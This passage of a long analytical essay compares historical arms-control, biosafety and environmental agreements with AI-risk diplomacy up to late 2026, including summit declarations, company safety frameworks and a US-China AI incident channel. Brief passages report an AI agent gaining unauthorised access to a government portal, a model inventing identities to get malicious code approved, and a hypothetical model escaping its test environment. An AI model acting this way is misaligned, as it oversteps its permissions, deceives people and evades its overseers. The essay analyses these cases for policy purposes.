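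The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced Soviet leaders. Hardly any record survives of what the scientists told them, and the leaders also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* considers two explanations about equally likely. Either the leaders still hoped that missile defence would work, so the scientists' warnings mattered a great deal, or they had already decided it would not, so they gave up little by limiting it.

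Local opposition in the United States also helped to produce an international agreement. In slides for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel recounts that the US Army planned to place nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress then began to listen to scientists who thought the system too easy to defeat. In von Hippel's account, this forced President Nixon to trade the system away for Soviet limits.

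The treaty also let each side use its own satellites to detect cheating, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. Missile defence needs large radars, which are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

Pugwash has received credit for many other agreements, and some of that credit is doubtful. British Pugwash links the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests to a 1962 Pugwash proposal to monitor tests with earthquake sensors in sealed boxes. But those sensors were mainly meant for underground tests, which the treaty did not cover because the governments could not agree on inspections. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that informal influence is hard to assess and that many relevant records remain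 secret. They also describe critics who thought Western scientists campaigning for arms control were unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy.

### Asilomar

Biologists reached their own agreement in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Researchers had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying a gene from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, which they seem to have done.

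The participants at the meeting agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had safety measures that matched its estimated risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The participants advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

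As with the later pause in bird flu research, agreement was easier because the community was small and depended on funders who could withdraw grants. Scientists also gain little from an experiment they can't publish, so anyone who broke the agreement would have had to give up the credit or reveal the violation. The participants had selfish reasons to agree too. Lawyers at the meeting warned them about lawsuits, and many feared that politicians would impose stricter rules. Above all, the agreement let them go back to work. Their situation was close to a coordination game, in which each would accept reasonable precautions if competitors did the same.

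The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. That probably helped the meeting succeed, but it also left out the use of the technology that governments had most reason to hide.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after Asilomar. It prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

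A Soviet document from September 1972 listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals. The document comes from Millionshchikov's papers and appears in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Italy. Within about two years, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, partly with the new genetic methods. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference during the same period.

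In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented this explanation to American scientists, many of whom found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued.

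Friendly contact between scientists had helped a false belief to spread. The Americans at Pugwash could test an argument about missile defence themselves, but they could not check a claim about a closed Soviet city until they were able to go there. In terms of the earlier payoff example, the expected penalty for cheating was close to zero because detection was so unlikely. Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that the United States had ended its own programme, as it had announced in 1969. Inspections might have reassured them about the American programme as well as exposing their own, although vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment.

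### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

Two environmental treaties allow a closer comparison because both came out of long public negotiations with extensive scientific advice. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and CFC production has almost ended. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and world emissions kept rising.

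The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade rules. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise his argument that the negotiators banned trade in the controlled substances between members and non-members rather than setting a global goal. The ban also discouraged firms from moving production to countries outside the treaty.

An invented example shows how this can change countries' incentives. Suppose ten countries use CFCs. Replacing them costs a country 5, and each country that does so gives all ten a health benefit of 1. A country that acts spends 5 and gets back only 1 from its own effort. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by waiting, whatever the others do, yet each would gain 5 if all ten acted.

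Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If only two others have joined, a country loses seven partners by joining and two by staying out. If all nine others have joined, it loses none by joining and nine by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice once seven others are in. This is a coordination game in which everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable, and talk can help countries reach the better result. Montreal's negotiators also protected the first countries to sign by having the treaty take effect only after 11 countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

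The Kyoto Protocol had a similar threshold but no comparable trade penalty. Barrett explains that, to take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. American senators wanted to vote it down, but President Clinton refused to submit it without "meaningful participation" by important developing countries. The treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty.

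In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) gives a more general reason for Kyoto's weakness. He proves that in one form of the prisoner's dilemma, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. The other members must be willing to punish a country that breaks the agreement. If they can only punish a polluter by polluting more themselves, they suffer too, so the polluter may not believe the threat.

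The rival explanation is that CFCs were an easier problem. A small number of companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that the health benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The most important country therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered almost the whole economy, and in 1997 nothing could replace them as cheaply.

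Money also mattered in the Montreal Protocol, which China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The OECD lists this financing mechanism among the protocol's main innovations and describes its trade restrictions as novel.

These explanations partly reinforce each other. If substitutes reduce the cost in the example from 5 to 3, a country gains by joining once six others have joined, instead of seven. If they reduce it below 1, each country will replace its CFCs without a treaty. Trade penalties probably mattered most for countries that could afford the change but would have preferred to let others make it. Because nearly every country joined, members seldom had to use the penalties, and nobody can measure how many countries joined because of them.

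### Agreements before and after the internet

Most of the strongest agreements came before ordinary people used the internet. Besides the treaties above, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their sites. That treaty ended in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

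This timing is evidence against the idea that more communication steadily produces more cooperation. It is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that communication helps when other conditions are right. By the 1970s governments already had telephones, jets and satellites, so the internet gave their negotiators little that they lacked. It changed what citizens could read and say far more. Arms control also became more complicated when it had to consider China as well as the two superpowers, and governments may have made the easier agreements first.

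In 2016 countries extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. In 2018 scientists who shared measurements across borders reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, a violation that official reports had missed. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the findings became public and China acted against illegal producers. This supports the earlier suggestion that communication technology may help more with verification than with persuasion.

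### Comparing so few cases

The cases differ more in what the parties could check and what they would lose by cheating than in who could talk.

| Case | Who talked | Main check on cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Diplomats | Disputed | No agreement |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Diplomats and scientists | Satellites | Lasted 30 years, with one major violation |
| Asilomar | Scientists | Funders and colleagues | Researchers largely complied |
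| Biological Weapons Convention | Diplomats | None that worked | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol | Diplomats, scientists and industry | Trade rules, reports and air samples | Nearly ended CFC production |
| Kyoto Protocol | Diplomats, scientists and industry | Emissions reports | United States stayed out and Canada left |

Kyoto shows that checking is not enough by itself. Everyone could see how much Canada was emitting, but nobody could make it stay.

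Even this modest pattern could be misleading. The cases differ in the number of parties, how much they stood to lose through restraint, how easily compliance could be checked and how strong the rivalry was. If each feature could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, but the table has only six cases, so several explanations could fit them equally well.

These cases are also famous because they succeeded or failed dramatically. One reader of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a doctoral student of arms control, warned that readers would learn little about scientists' meetings in general from a case chosen for its success. The author replied that the case was meant to show how much such meetings can achieve at their best. That is a reasonable aim, but someone deciding whether to pay for a new series of meetings would also need to know how many earlier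 ones achieved nothing.

Secrecy creates a further bias. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, but researchers have ready access to the messages from only one, the 1967 war. If a short message on another occasion kept a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, historians may have overlooked it because no crisis followed.

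## Governments and laboratories talking about AI risk

People worried about AI can reach one another far more easily than the diplomats who argued over the Baruch Plan could. Researchers in California and Beijing can read each other's papers the day they appear, and the American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026. Since 2023, this contact has led to a good deal of shared knowledge and several statements of common goals, but governments and companies have changed what they do much less.

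### Shared knowledge

The most ambitious attempt to give governments the same facts is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain commissioned it in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, with more than 100 contributing experts, in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominate advisers, as do the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The advisers comment on drafts but can't veto them, and the report recommends no policies, much like the panel in Drexler's fact forum.

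Governments approve the summary of each major UN climate assessment line by line. This is slow and lets officials soften the wording, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily deny it later. Bengio's team can write faster and more bluntly, but no government has to accept the result. Bengio told *Time* that the United States, which had backed the first edition of its report, declined to back the second.

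Experts still disagree about some of the most important questions. According to the second edition, some consider it implausible that AI systems will escape human control, while others think it likely enough to need urgent work. They also disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate, and the report considers it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply before 2030. This uncertainty creates what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may address the wrong danger, but by the time there is proof it may be too late to act. In the disaster games described earlier, groups that didn't know the threshold at which the danger began mostly failed to cooperate. The report gives governments a better description of that uncertainty, but they can't use it to locate the threshold.

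The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals rather than national delegates and summarise the evidence once a year. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. American officials can still read the panel's reports, but findings are most useful in a negotiation when both sides accept them as a starting point, and the United States has avoided committing to do so.

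Government testing institutes share methods as well as conclusions. Their network began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. After the joint trials described earlier, they ran a third in 2025 that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking. The first trial had shown that small differences in set-up could change a model's score, so two governments could test the same model honestly and reach different verdicts. Any future limit on dangerous capabilities would need common methods, or each side would measure compliance its own way. But China, whose measurements Washington would most need to trust, is not a member. It created its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025.

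Rival companies have shared some knowledge too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Neither had to disclose how it trained its models, so the exchange revealed little that would help a competitor catch up.

### What the summits declared

The Bletchley summit also produced the clearest common statement about the danger. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Statements from later summits had more signatories but included less about catastrophe.

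| Summit | Who endorsed its statement | Who did not | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Finding thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | US and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
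| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Access, skills and growth |

At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to set thresholds for unacceptable AI risk before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. In New Delhi, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little of anyone.

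None of these texts is binding, so signing one commits a government to very little. Some governments have still refused to sign, apparently because they expect others to quote the words back at them. Refusals can therefore be more informative than signatures. The United States and Britain both refused to sign at Paris for different reasons, which a count of signatures would not show. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, while Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

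### Open letters and company promises

The open letters on AI are a more direct test of whether easy communication leads to cooperation, because they spread online and anyone could sign them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures. Because it was so easy to sign, the early list included forged signatures, among them Xi Jinping's. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

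In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a shorter statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did several Chinese academics. Eight days later the British government announced the summit that was held at Bletchley Park. Officials may already have been planning it, so the statement was probably not the only cause. But this is still the optimists' best example from AI, because a warning that spread in hours was followed within about a year by a summit, a common declaration and a standing scientific report.

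In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, but the heads of the largest laboratories did not, and no government imposed the ban.

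The laboratory heads signed the statement that contained no specific demands of them, but neither appeal for a halt led to one, as the theory would predict. A company can sincerely think that everyone should slow down and still believe that slowing down alone would only give the lead to somebody less careful. Such a company is in the position of a stag hunt player who doubts the other player's restraint.

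The companies' own promises now seem to depend more on what their rivals do. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Most then published safety frameworks, which was a real change in conduct. But in April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. One of its founders said that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

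Promises like these could support a general agreement, because a company that restrains itself only if others do would still comply with it. They also suit a company that never wants to stop, since it can usually blame a competitor. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart until someone offers them a deal that binds everybody.

The debate over AI risk intensified in September 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

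President Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. China's leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the advantage to the United States. Both governments had received the same message within days. Aumann's objection to promises also applies to these warnings, because a company or country that wanted its rival to slow down would issue the same warning whether or not it believed it.

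### The US-China agreement of September 2026

Despite that exchange, the two governments agreed on a dialogue by the end of the month. Their previous attempt had been a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. But in November 2024, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

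Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. This time trade negotiators coordinated the talks. Fudan University, in Shanghai, considered this practical because the trade teams already had a relatively frequent and stable channel. Officials who talk regularly are more likely to answer a call, and unanswered calls were the weakness of the military hotline with China. However, the arrangement also means that disputes about tariffs could disrupt work on AI safety.

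US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism during that month's trade round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

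The presidents endorsed the idea during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes both in nearly identical terms, but refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

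"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement never uses it, though this may be only a matter of taste. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable than present systems, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could later argue that the system involved was not advanced enough to count as superintelligence.

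Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. His argument resembles the case for the 1963 hotline, which also did not require either side to give up a weapon.

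### What nobody had defined

A week after the speech, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report. Two recent cases from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* show why this is hard to settle. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Neither happened in China, but both showed what American models could do without permission. The first also harmed Australia, which is not part of the U.S.-China channel.

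*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. They first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. The post argues that the channel can't remain a verbal promise.

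A deadline would make it harder for a government to excuse its silence. If both governments had 24 hours to report any model that copied itself to outside computers, an unreported case that later came to light would be a breach. Without a rule, a government that kept quiet could say it judged the incident too minor to report.

Governments have the least incentive to report an AI incident when a warning would be most useful. Suppose an American model escapes its testing environment and reaches computers in China. Reporting it would do Washington 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the report reveals about the model. If China finds the model first and takes it for an attack, the harm to Washington is 10. If the chance of discovery is 40%, the expected harm from silence is 4, so Washington should report. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is only 1, and a government that considers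 only its own interests will say nothing. China would therefore mostly hear about incidents it was likely to notice anyway. Better detection would lead governments to report more honestly, just as satellites supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

An incident channel is also used only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods touches on this, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to use them.

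### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the wider meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's official account describes Trump as also calling for cooperation, but names no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not define them, so it is weak evidence that the leaders agreed on anything beyond the phrase.

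Bessent made the most definite claim the next day, when he said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the rule first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations. The second version is much narrower. An air-defence system that picks targets within seconds makes military decisions, but few people would call each one a major operation.

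If the rule covers conventional weapons, it goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear ones. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether an officer judged a recommendation or approved it without thinking it through. Both sides may still keep the promise without checks in some cases, because commanders have their own reasons not to let software start a war. They are most likely to break it where waiting for a human would slow a weapon enough to lose a battle.

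It isn't clear that the November exchange promised in September took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But reports by AsiaOne and EconoTimes mention no separate session of officials, no agreed definition of an incident and no date for opening the channel. On 24 November, Caixin's caption to Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as planned for that month.

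### Two readings of the agreement

On a hopeful reading, China and the United States began building a crisis channel before a crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow waited until after the Cuban missile crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), which quotes him, also reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. The two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which would matter if an AI incident looked like an attack. 玉渊谭天 found people involved in the two countries' AI contacts more optimistic than a few months before. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested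 that California could build trust with China first while Washington moved more slowly.

Sceptics can point to what the same officials said and did about the race. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that in early September Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this is likely to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

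Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China had proposed its own AI export controls in October. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and hugging briefly, with the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

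The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a channel can make a race less likely to end in an accidental war without slowing it. The superpowers kept building missiles for years after they installed their hotline. Bessent holds parts of both readings. He said in the same television interview that human control of weapons had "nothing to do with competition", and he thinks American laboratories must keep their lead.

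Both readings predict more meetings, and both are compatible with a published list of contacts or a successful test call, so these events would be of little help in choosing between them. The optimists would have stronger evidence if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing incident that the other had not noticed, or if both answered it promptly during a dispute over chips or Taiwan. The sceptics' case would be stronger if journalists or hackers revealed a serious incident that neither government had reported through the channel, or if Beijing suspended the dialogue in response to new chip controls, much as it refused the American defence secretary's call in 2023.

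To refute the claim that the race continues as before, a government would have to make a sacrifice, such as delaying a powerful model until it passed a test the two sides had agreed on, or letting the other side check a limit on computing power. Even a perfectly working channel between them would not be enough. The next occasion to announce such a step is the presidents' meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
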